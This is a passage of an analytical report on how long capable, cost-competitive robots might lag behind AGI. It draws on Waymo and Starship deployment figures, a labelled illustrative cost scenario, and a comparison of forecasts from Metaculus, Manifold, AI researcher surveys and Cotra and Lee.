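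The best figures for rides cover only California, where the regulator publishes them. Waymo completed about 357,000 driverless rides a week there in September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). A Bloomberg breakdown reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) gives San Francisco more than 1,200 cars and Los Angeles more than 900, which works out at about 24 rides per car per day. If cars in other states were equally busy, Waymo's national total would be roughly 700,000 rides a week. Herger's headline gives a higher figure, 4 million a month (over 900,000 a week), but only as a question.

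It is much harder to tell whether those rides cost less than rides with human drivers. Alphabet reports Waymo's results as part of a division called Other Bets, which took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). The loss covers the whole division, so it doesn't give the cost of a ride or a car, and a company can lose money on expansion while making a profit on each ride. But the accounts don't show that Waymo has reached cost parity either.

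Hubbard's data helps explain why Waymo's costs may still be high. In the third quarter, 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in California had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the second. The cars therefore drove about 1.9 miles for every mile with a passenger. Remote staff helped a stopped car about four times per 100 rides. The rate of remote help per mile was the same in both quarters, so empty driving uses staff time as well as electricity and tyres. In the cost formula, empty miles lower the robot's useful output and remote help raises supervision costs.

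Waymo has thus put thousands of cars into service without public evidence of cost parity, because its owner and investors can pay for the losses. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a report that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. Growing from 4,000 to 20,000 cars in 14 months would mean doubling the fleet about every six months.

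Demand has been growing more slowly than that. California rides were up 50% in September from a year earlier, a rate that doubles them in about 20 months. In the third quarter, Waymo drove 18% more miles there than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides. One of Hubbard's explanations is that the fleet has grown faster than demand, although Waymo may also have been preparing for service in new areas. Deployment could therefore reach a threshold based on the number of vehicles well before it reaches one based on useful work.

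### Starship's delivery robots

Starship Technologies, founded in Estonia in 2014, makes six-wheeled robots that carry groceries and hot food along pavements. They weigh about 35 kg and travel at no more than 6 km/h (Stenlund, 2026, *Robot med sex hjul levererar pizza billigare än människor*), so their mistakes are far less dangerous than a driverless car's.

The technology worked early. In 2017 a person walked behind every robot in a Washington trial, but by spring 2020 hundreds of robots were serving paying customers, and Starship said only a handful of people were overseeing them worldwide. Lee followed one across a university campus that spring and wrote that "the technology works now", in an article Webex republished as *The pandemic is bringing us closer to our robot takeout future*. He thought there could soon be thousands of robots, and eventually millions.

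| Date | Starship robots |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 127 |
| About 2020 | 700 |
| About 2022 | 2,000 |
| End of 2025 | 2,414 |
| April 2026 | More than 3,000 |

The fleet did reach thousands, but then its growth slowed sharply. Full Stack Economics' *I ordered robot takeout on two campuses with wildly different results* reports that in about 2022 Starship's commercial chief, Ryan Tuohy, told Lee the cost per delivery was low enough for the company to expand as fast as it could. Over the next three years or so, the fleet grew by only about a fifth. The fleet figures come from different statements, which may count robots slightly differently.

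Starship says its robots deliver groceries for $3 to $4 less than couriers do (Starship Technologies, 2026). Stenlund reports that the company is close to a cost of under £1 per delivery, and that staff help the robots about 87% less often per kilometre than they used to. But Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) gives about $1 per delivery only as a long-term target. These are a seller's figures, but if they are even roughly right, Starship reached cost parity long before its robots became common.

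Starship says its delivery robots make about one in five grocery deliveries in Finland, so they have already reached a threshold of 20% of deliveries in that market. They are a long way from it for British takeaways. Starship has a little over 3,000 robots worldwide, while the United Kingdom alone has an estimated 295,000 delivery drivers, according to openDemocracy (2026).

In 2022, Lee attributed Starship's slow growth to its selling a service rather than a product like a phone. Before it can open in a new place, it has to get permission, map the pavements, hire staff and sign up shops. This can go quickly when officials feel the urgency, as in Fairfax City, Virginia, which had robots within a few weeks at the start of the pandemic. By the time he spoke with Cotra, Lee was less sure of the reason for the slow growth. He suggested a combination of engineering work on reliability, human labour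 for maintenance and thin profit margins.

Margins seem to be an important part of the delay in deployment. A robot that is $3 cheaper than a courier still has to make enough deliveries to cover the cost of opening in each new town. In June 2026 Starship announced that it was closing its American campus services and moving more than 1,200 robots to grocery delivery, where it expects to earn more. Those robots were already working, so a company with working technology may still take years to find customers who make expansion worthwhile.

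### Why AGI might change the pattern

Some of Waymo's and Starship's delays came from work that AGI could do. Engineers have to map each new city and adapt the software to it, which limits how many cities Waymo can launch in at once. AGI could drive in an unfamiliar city as a person does, or prepare a hundred cities in parallel. It should also cope better with the unusual situations that make up the last 1% of cases, so the cars would need less remote help.

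AGI would also let one robot do several kinds of paid work. A Starship robot can only carry things, so it sits idle when a town orders too few groceries. A general-purpose robot could stock shelves in the morning and clean in the evening, so its owner wouldn't need a large market for any one service.

Other delays would be harder to shorten. In 2026, more than ten years after its first driverless ride, Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months and then returned to them gradually. California's regulator did not approve Waymo's expansion to Sacramento and San Diego until August of that year. An AGI might write the applications much faster, but regulators would still want to see how the machines behave in practice. Robots in a company's own factories would face fewer of these obstacles than taxis on public roads.

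The two cases may also make deployment look too easy, because neither company had to wait for new hardware that was hard to build. Waymo fitted its equipment to Chrysler minivans and then Jaguar cars, which came from existing factories, and Starship's robot is a box on wheels. Waymo still had only about 4,000 cars after eleven years, which a shortage of car factories can't explain. Humanoids could also be held back by a shortage of gearboxes.

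The taxi and delivery cases are useful evidence of how long it takes to turn a first success into an ordinary service, but they provide very little evidence of how fast a new kind of robot could go into mass production. A forecast that reused Waymo's eleven years would include delays that AGI could remove and omit manufacturing delays that AGI might not remove.

### A worked scenario

The scenario below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast. AGI arrives in year 0, and robots can do a stated set of physical tasks in year 2. At that point:

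- A robot costs $150,000 installed and lasts five years.
- Maintenance costs 10% of the price each year.
- The robot works 5,000 hours a year at half human speed.
- Supervision and AI computing cost $8 an hour and halve every year.
- Electricity costs 10 cents an hour.
- Manufacturers have built 500,000 robots in total. That total doubles every year, and each doubling cuts the price by 20%.

The cost formula then gives, for year 2:

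[150,000 × (1/5 + 0.10)/5,000 + 8 + 0.10] / 0.5 = (9 + 8 + 0.10) / 0.5 = $34.20 per human-equivalent hour

By year 3 the robot costs $120,000, so the machine and its upkeep come to $7.20 an hour. Supervision costs $4 an hour, and the total is $22.60. The same steps give the other rows.

With a round 2,000-hour working year, each robot counts as 1.25 workers.

| End of year | Robots built so far | Installed price | Machine and upkeep, per hour | Supervision and computing, per hour | Cost per human-equivalent hour | Worker-equivalents |
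|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 million | $150,000 | $9.00 | $8.00 | $34.20 | 0.6 million |
| 3 | 1 million | $120,000 | $7.20 | $4.00 | $22.60 | 1.25 million |
| 4 | 2 million | $96,000 | $5.76 | $2.00 | $15.70 | 2.5 million |
| 5 | 4 million | $76,800 | $4.61 | $1.00 | $11.40 | 5 million |
| 6 | 8 million | $61,400 | $3.69 | $0.50 | $8.60 | 10 million |
| 7 | 16 million | $49,200 | $2.95 | $0.25 | $6.60 | 20 million |
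| 8 | 32 million | $39,300 | $2.36 | $0.13 | $5.20 | 40 million |
| 9 | 64 million | $31,500 | $1.89 | $0.06 | $4.10 | 80 million |
| 10 | 128 million | $25,200 | $1.51 | $0.03 | $3.30 | 160 million |
| 13 | 1,024 million | $12,900 | $0.77 | Under $0.01 | $1.80 | 1,280 million |

In year 3 of the scenario, robots become cheaper than a worker who costs $30 an hour, and in year 8 they become cheaper than one who costs $6. They do the work of 10 million people in year 6, 100 million in year 10 and a billion in year 13. The cost and deployment milestones therefore overlap, with robots reaching the first deployment threshold two years before they match the cost of the $6 worker. The lag behind AGI could be put at two years or at thirteen, depending on which milestone is used.

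The table counts every robot ever built, including those that have worn out. Worn-out robots are only about 3% of the total, because output doubles every year and most robots are therefore new. Excluding them and using the standard 2,080-hour work year would delay each threshold by about five weeks.

Some of the scenario's inputs are optimistic. It assumes that a robot lasts 25,000 working hours, which is more than any Digit could have worked by the time of Agility's filing. The production figures are more plausible at first. Manufacturers make 2 million robots in year 5, within the 1.5 to 3 million a year that Denain and Rivière think humanoid makers could clearly reach three years after a surge in demand. In year 13 they make about 500 million, more than five times the world's current annual car production, and there is little evidence on whether they could make that many.

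### What happens when the assumptions change

The next table shows the results of changing the production doubling time, and then the date when robots become capable. Each entry is the first year-end at which the scenario meets the milestone.

| Scenario | Robots capable | Parity at $30 | Parity at $6 | 10 million workers' output | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 8 | Year 6 | Year 10 | Year 13 |
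| Total output doubles every six months | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 6 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 |
| Total output doubles every two years | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 13 | Year 10 | Year 17 | Year 24 |
| Robots capable three years later, and everything else waits | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 11 | Year 9 | Year 13 | Year 16 |
| Robots capable three years later, but nothing else waits | Year 5 | Year 5 | Year 8 | Year 6 | Year 10 | Year 13 |

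The doubling time doesn't affect when robots reach cost parity with the $30 worker. Robots start out only slightly too expensive, and most of the saving in the following year comes from cheaper supervision and computing, neither of which depends on how many robots manufacturers build. Even if the robot's price never fell, an hour of its work would cost $26.20 in year 3.

If a robot's price stayed at $150,000, the cost of its work would never drop below about $18, however cheap the AI became, so it could not undercut the $6 worker. The date of parity with that worker therefore depends on how fast production grows, and ranges from year 6 with the fastest production to year 13 with the slowest. The billion-worker threshold varies even more, from year 8 to year 24. With output doubling every two years, about 18% of the robots ever built would have worn out, adding roughly seven months to each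 deployment date in that row.

The effect of a later capability date depends on whether manufacturers wait for it. If they hold back production until robots are capable, and supervision costs start falling only then, a three-year setback delays every milestone by three years. If production and computing costs stay on schedule, the setback delays parity with the $30 worker by two years and does not delay any later milestone. In that case, the world would have four million robots by year 5 and could put them to work with a software update.

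Between years 2 and 5, customers would have to spend roughly $300 to $400 billion on 3.5 million robots that couldn't yet do the stated tasks. They might do so if the robots could already do simpler jobs, such as moving bins in warehouses, or if investors were confident that the software was nearly ready. If the hands turned out to be at fault rather than the software, many of the robots would need new parts. The true dates would probably fall between the last two rows.

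The scenario also assumes that every robot starts work as soon as it leaves the factory, which Starship's history makes doubtful. If getting permits, installing the robots and finding customers took a year on average, every deployment date in the original scenario would be a year later.

Early breakdowns would have a larger effect on costs. Lee accepts that manufacturing costs become very predictable once production is clearly doubling, but he worries about durability, which the learning curve doesn't cover. If robots lasted one year instead of five and nothing else changed, parity with the $30 worker would move from year 3 to year 6, and with the $6 worker from year 8 to year 13. At any time, half of all robots ever built would have worn out, but because output doubles every year, this would delay the deployment thresholds by only one year.

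## Published forecasts sorted by what they forecast

As in the worked scenario, published forecasts differ partly because they use different milestones. Most give a calendar date for some event in robotics rather than a lag after AGI. To get the lag, readers have to subtract a date for AGI, which often comes from a different forecaster.

### AI that could survive without people

Cotra and Lee both forecast what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. Such AI would run the mines, power plants, chip factories and robots it depends on, so it could keep growing its population even if every human died. Cotra says this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance of never happening.

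Both numbers are counted from 2026, so neither is a lag after AGI. The end point depends on capability and deployment but not on wages. Robots must be able to do every job in the AI supply chain, and there must be enough of them to do all that work.

These forecasts are for the same event, so the 40-year gap between them mostly reflects disagreement about timing. Part of the gap may come from the forecasters picturing different routes to that event. Cotra's forecast covers any route to self-sufficiency, including one in which superintelligent AI skips robots and designs tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She gives no separate forecast for robots.

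Lee also estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cost-effective, easily repaired robots. By a prototype he means a robot with all the characteristics one would expect from a human, and he thinks no current humanoid is close. His estimate is a true lag, but it is measured from the prototype rather than from AGI. Subtracting it from his median of 50 years leaves 30 to 40 years for building the prototype and clearing any other obstacles.

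Cotra replies that companies already make thousands of humanoids, and she suspects that poor software is the robots' main limitation. If she is right, the 10 to 20 years may already have started. If manufacturers made 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and doubled production every year, about 100 million would exist by 2036, which is within Cotra's ten years and at the fast end of Lee's range. They therefore mostly disagree about whether today's robot bodies are nearly good enough.

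Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people would still be needed near the end. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could sustain a large AI population with the help of only thousands of people. Lee thinks it would take far more people because the leftover jobs are scattered around the world.

Lee and Cotra would both give earlier dates for a weaker milestone, such as AI running a society by directing people through earpieces. Lee estimates that it would come a decade or more earlier, which puts his median at about 40 years away or less. Cotra's date would presumably also move earlier, to less than ten years away, so their forecasts would still differ.

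Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would suggest he is wrong, even if the robots weren't amazing. If robotics advanced quickly but companies built few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role. Humanoid shipments have roughly tripled in 2026, which is weak evidence against his view, but most of those robots went to entertainment, research and other uses outside factories and warehouses.

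### Newman's "few years"

In a 2023 essay, Steve Newman described a rollout lasting years and probably decades. He later made one of the few forecasts that count from a point close to AGI, expecting "highly capable physical robots" no more than a few years after an AI that can do most knowledge work. A reader of his blog, Second Thoughts, pointed out that more than a quarter of US GDP comes from industries that depend on physical labour, and asked how plausible the forecast was.

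Newman gave three reasons. Robot software was improving quickly with the methods that had worked for language models. An AI that could do most knowledge work would further speed up progress in software, and possibly in hardware too. And once capable robots looked achievable, the potential profits would attract heavy investment. He called all of this "handwaving" and said he was unsure about the pace of hardware progress.

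This doesn't contradict his 2023 essay, in which the rollout ends when a factory owner can order a thousand affordable androids by phone. "Highly capable" robots could be rare and expensive. His later claim is about the capability delay, but he doesn't specify any tasks or a level of reliability, so it would be hard to prove wrong. His first two reasons also mostly concern software, the less disputed half of the problem.

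### What AI researchers were asked

The most widely quoted dates come from surveys in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive. They defined this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Every task" includes physical work, and "more cheaply" requires at least cost parity, although the definition doesn't specify which workers the machines must undercut.

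Survey respondents also estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Both questions were about feasibility, not how many machines would be in use.

| Survey year | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
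| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2047 and 2116 dates both already include robots. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task more cheaply could also do every job. The 69-year gap between the dates is therefore an effect of wording and provides almost no evidence about how long robots would lag behind AGI.

*This is when robots will start beating humans at every task*, a news article by Weller and Gould, added to the confusion by presenting the 2016 survey results as a forecast about robots. It also mistakenly gave 2051 as the date for all tasks, ten years earlier than the survey's date. The 352 respondents had published at two machine learning conferences, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), so they weren't chosen for their knowledge of motors or factories.

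The survey answers are now mainly of historical interest. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the forecast date for AI to do every task moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, but by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd (2026) recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had already solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

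AI Futures Project's survey *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also uses the abbreviation HLMI, but its "human-level machine intelligence" means AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. Its median date is 2030. Readers could easily mistake 2030 and 2047 for forecasts of the same thing, but only the 2047 forecast requires machines that can do physical work.

An older survey, *The future(s) of unpaid work* (Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues, 2023), asked experts how much of the time people spend on domestic tasks could be automated. Their average answer was 39% within ten years. This is a forecast of partial capability, since people would still have to do the rest of the work. Among the experts, Japanese men were notably pessimistic, which the researchers linked to how unequally Japanese couples divide housework.

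### Household robots on forecasting platforms

Metaculus and Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts, have questions with much clearer end points. On Manifold, a household robot has to do at least five complete chores, such as doing the laundry from sorting to putting away, in a variety of homes. It can fail at most 5% of the time and take up to five times as long as a person. The robot can cost any amount and doesn't have to be on general sale, so the question is only about capability.

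Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* gave a 49% chance of such a robot before 2030 when last recorded in December 2025, down from 67% that January. One trader's explanation was that "timelines have extended in general". Another trader discounted Figure's promotional videos because a company can arrange the scene, train for it and film several takes.

Figure's later trial partly addresses that complaint, because it took place in 30 rented homes that the robots had never entered before. But the robots attempted only three chores and failed 44% of the time, so they were still far from meeting Manifold's conditions.

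Forecasters on Metaculus (2024) were more cautious than those on Manifold about a similar question. In October 2025 their median date for a reliable, general household robot was August 2032, and the middle half of their forecasts ran from April 2029 to June 2038. That implies roughly a 30% chance before 2030. Only 53 people had answered, and differences in the two questions' exact conditions may explain some of the gap.

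The same site's forecasters gave July 2041 for a robot that can change a baby's nappy. That is nine years later than their date for a robot that does laundry and loads the dishwasher, even though most people would say that robot can do housework.

In December 2026, Metaculus' *Questions by exmateriae* showed an estimate of August 2032 for general-purpose robots that can build a small house on their own. Yann Rivière, who co-wrote the Epoch AI studies, posts robotics questions there as exmateriae. The date is surprisingly early, since construction is much harder to automate than warehouse work according to Epoch AI's survey, and no robot had yet made a full attempt at assembling flat-pack furniture. Only 16 people had made forecasts, so a few more could change the estimate a lot.

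### Prices, sales and jobs

Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* concerns a robot that costs less than $20,000 and can learn new tasks from video. In July 2026, its 112 forecasters gave such a robot a 74% chance of being commercially available before 2030, up from 45% the previous October. A forecast about a robot's price like this one can be mistaken for a forecast of cost parity.

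A $20,000 robot working one shift at half human speed, with the maintenance and supervision costs used earlier, would cost about $10 per human-equivalent hour. At a tenth of human speed, it would cost about $51. Both robots could meet the conditions of the Metaculus question, but only the faster one would cost less than an American labourer. The question therefore helps forecast P in the cost formula, but not q.

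Other questions are about the number of robots. In October 2025, 23 forecasters expected people to buy 3.47 million humanoids for domestic tasks before 2031, according to Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024). That looks high, because steady growth to IDC's forecast for 2030 would give a total of only about 1.5 million humanoids of every kind, including those in factories and theme parks.

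Manifold's *Will 1M humanoid robots be manufactured before 2033?* stood at 76% in December 2025. This question has a lower threshold and allows two more years to reach it, and it includes robots that never do useful work. Rivière's question about US homes is closer to measuring deployment because it uses several criteria for widespread use. In December 2026, its 18 forecasters expected 3.77 of them to be met before 2033.

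According to Fortune (2026), Bank of America expected manufacturers to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. The bank also forecast 3 billion humanoids by 2060. The 2026 forecast is nearly double Counterpoint's projection for that year, but it is plausible if the Chinese industry committee's much higher count is right. The 2030 forecast is higher than IDC's, but less than double it. If each of the 3 billion robots did half a worker's job, together they would do about three quarters of the world's current physical work.

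Employment is a less direct measure. Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* covers changes in the number of American manual jobs by 2027, 2030 and 2035, and its forecasters disagree about which delay matters. Nathan Metzger thinks several companies will almost inevitably sell competent general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030. Ľuboš Saloky describes humanoids as still experimental, slow and expensive. Rivière points out that eliminating 7 million jobs would take many robots: 14 million if each did half a worker's job, or about 2.3 million if each did the work of three people.

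Even a perfect forecast of manual employment wouldn't show when robots will arrive. The number of manual jobs could fall because of a recession or conveyor belts. It could also rise while robots spread, if a construction boom created work faster than robots took it over.

Some forecasts concern events that don't mark the end of any delay. Metaculus forecasters expected Tesla's robots to be available to American consumers in May 2029, but a robot on sale may not be able to do much. Rivière's forecasters gave an 80% chance that some organisation or state would launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031. Such a project would shorten the deployment delay, but its launch would not itself produce robots.

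*Humanoids will have their 'GPT-3.5' moment within 5 years* (Ang, 2026) quotes Yao Maoqing, a co-founder of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, who expects that moment in three to five years. GPT-3.5 was the language model behind the first version of ChatGPT. This forecast is the vaguest because the comparison could refer to a jump in ability or to millions of people suddenly using robots, and those events could be years apart.

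### Forecasts tied to AGI

About 1,900 forecasters have answered the Metaculus question on general AI, which Barnett wrote. In October 2026, the median forecast was 8 November 2030, and the middle half fell between March 2028 and October 2036. Besides assembling the model car, the system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test (a conversation in which human judges try to expose it as a machine) and do well on tests of knowledge and programming.

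Manifold's copy of this question gave an expected date in 2036 when last recorded, in April 2026. Part of the difference from Metaculus is probably because Metaculus reports a median, while Manifold's expected date is an average, which a few very late possibilities can make years later.

Metaculus also has questions about what the world will be like a set time after AGI. Its forecasters expect the world economy to be growing by 7.41% a year five years after AGI, which would double it in just under ten years. The top of their middle range, 11.6%, is still well below the 19% a year implied by Binder's four-year doubling, though he measures energy rather than GDP.

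They also expect 39.7% of working-age Americans to have jobs five years after AGI, compared with close to 60% in recent years, which would mean losing about a third of jobs. AI could cause all of those losses without robots, since about 61% of American jobs aren't mainly physical. These forecasts do describe the world after AGI, but they don't separate robots from software, and only 28 and 35 people answered the questions.

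### What happens when dates are subtracted

Subtracting a forecast date for AGI from one for robots gives an estimate of the lag. The next table shows this calculation for the Metaculus household robot forecast, which had a median of August 2032.

| Source of the AGI date | Median date for AGI | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, every cognitive task | 2030 | About 2 years |
| Metaculus, general AI with a model car | November 2030 | Just under 2 years |
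| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2047 | About −15 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050 | About −18 years |

The last two dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The panel's definition of AGI leaves out physical work and requires AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert considers 80% likely.

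The negative lag, with household robots arriving 18 years before AGI, comes from combining one group's slow forecast for AI with another group's faster forecast for robots. Nobody on that panel said that would happen. Even if both medians came from the same people, they wouldn't be enough to work out the median lag, because they don't show whether robots are late in the same scenarios where AGI is late.

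A lag calculated by subtracting an AGI date from a robot date can also change when nothing about robots has changed. Todd expected AI to score 32% on a hard mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. But he and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. If people respond by moving their AGI dates five years earlier and leaving their robot dates alone, every lag calculated this way becomes five years longer.

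### The forecasts side by side

Of the forecasts below, only Newman's and the two Metaculus questions about the world five years later start at AGI or something close to it. Several models start once robots are already capable, so they leave out the capability delay. Grace and colleagues' surveys come closest to a forecast of cost parity for all work.

| Delay it belongs to | Forecast | Count starts | Event | Estimate |
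|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Newman, in Second Thoughts | AI does most knowledge work | Highly capable robots | A few years at most |
| Capability | Manifold | Calendar date | Reliable household robot | 49% before 2030 |
| Capability | Metaculus | Calendar date | Reliable household robot | August 2032 |
| Capability | Metaculus | Calendar date | Robots build a small house alone | August 2032 |
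| Capability | Metaculus | Calendar date | Robot changes a nappy | July 2041 |
| Capability | Lehdonvirta and colleagues | The survey, published in 2023 | Share of time on a domestic task that machines could save | 39% within ten years |
| Capability, in small part | Metaculus | Calendar date | General AI that can also assemble a model car | November 2030 |
| Capability and cost parity | *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | Calendar date | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
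| Capability and cost parity | *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | Calendar date | Every occupation fully automatable | 2116 |
| Cost parity and deployment | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Calendar date | Nearly all valuable work for under $25 an hour, at scale | 0.4% by 2043 |
| Capability and deployment | Cotra, in Cotra and Lee | 2026 | AI sustains itself without people | More likely than not within 10 years |
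| Capability and deployment | Lee, in Cotra and Lee | 2026 | AI sustains itself without people | Median of 50 years |
| Deployment | Lee, in Cotra and Lee | Working prototype | 100 million to a billion robots | 10 to 20 years |
| Deployment | Denain and Rivière | Jump in robot capability and demand | 5 to 10 million humanoids a year | Plausible after 3 years |
| Deployment | Todd's production estimate | Car factories start to convert | A billion robots a year | Perhaps under 5 years |
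| Deployment | Binder | Full automation | Energy output doubles | About 4 years |
| Deployment | Forethought | Robots start to multiply | Each of the first doublings | A few years |
| Deployment | Metaculus | Calendar date | Humanoids sold for domestic tasks | 3.47 million before 2031 |
| Deployment | Manifold | Calendar date | A million humanoids manufactured | 76% before 2033 |
| Deployment | Bank of America, in Fortune | Calendar date | 3 billion humanoids | 2060 |
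| None: price only | Metaculus | Calendar date | General-purpose robot under $20,000 | 74% before 2030 |
| None: on sale | Metaculus | Calendar date | Tesla robots available to US consumers | May 2029 |
| None: investment | Metaculus | Calendar date | A $500 billion robot manufacturing project | 80% before 2031 |
| None: includes software | Metaculus | AGI | World growth after five years | 7.41% a year |
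| None: includes software | Metaculus | AGI | US employment after five years | 39.7% |
| None: no testable event | Yao, in Ang | September 2026 | A "GPT-3.5" moment | 3 to 5 years |
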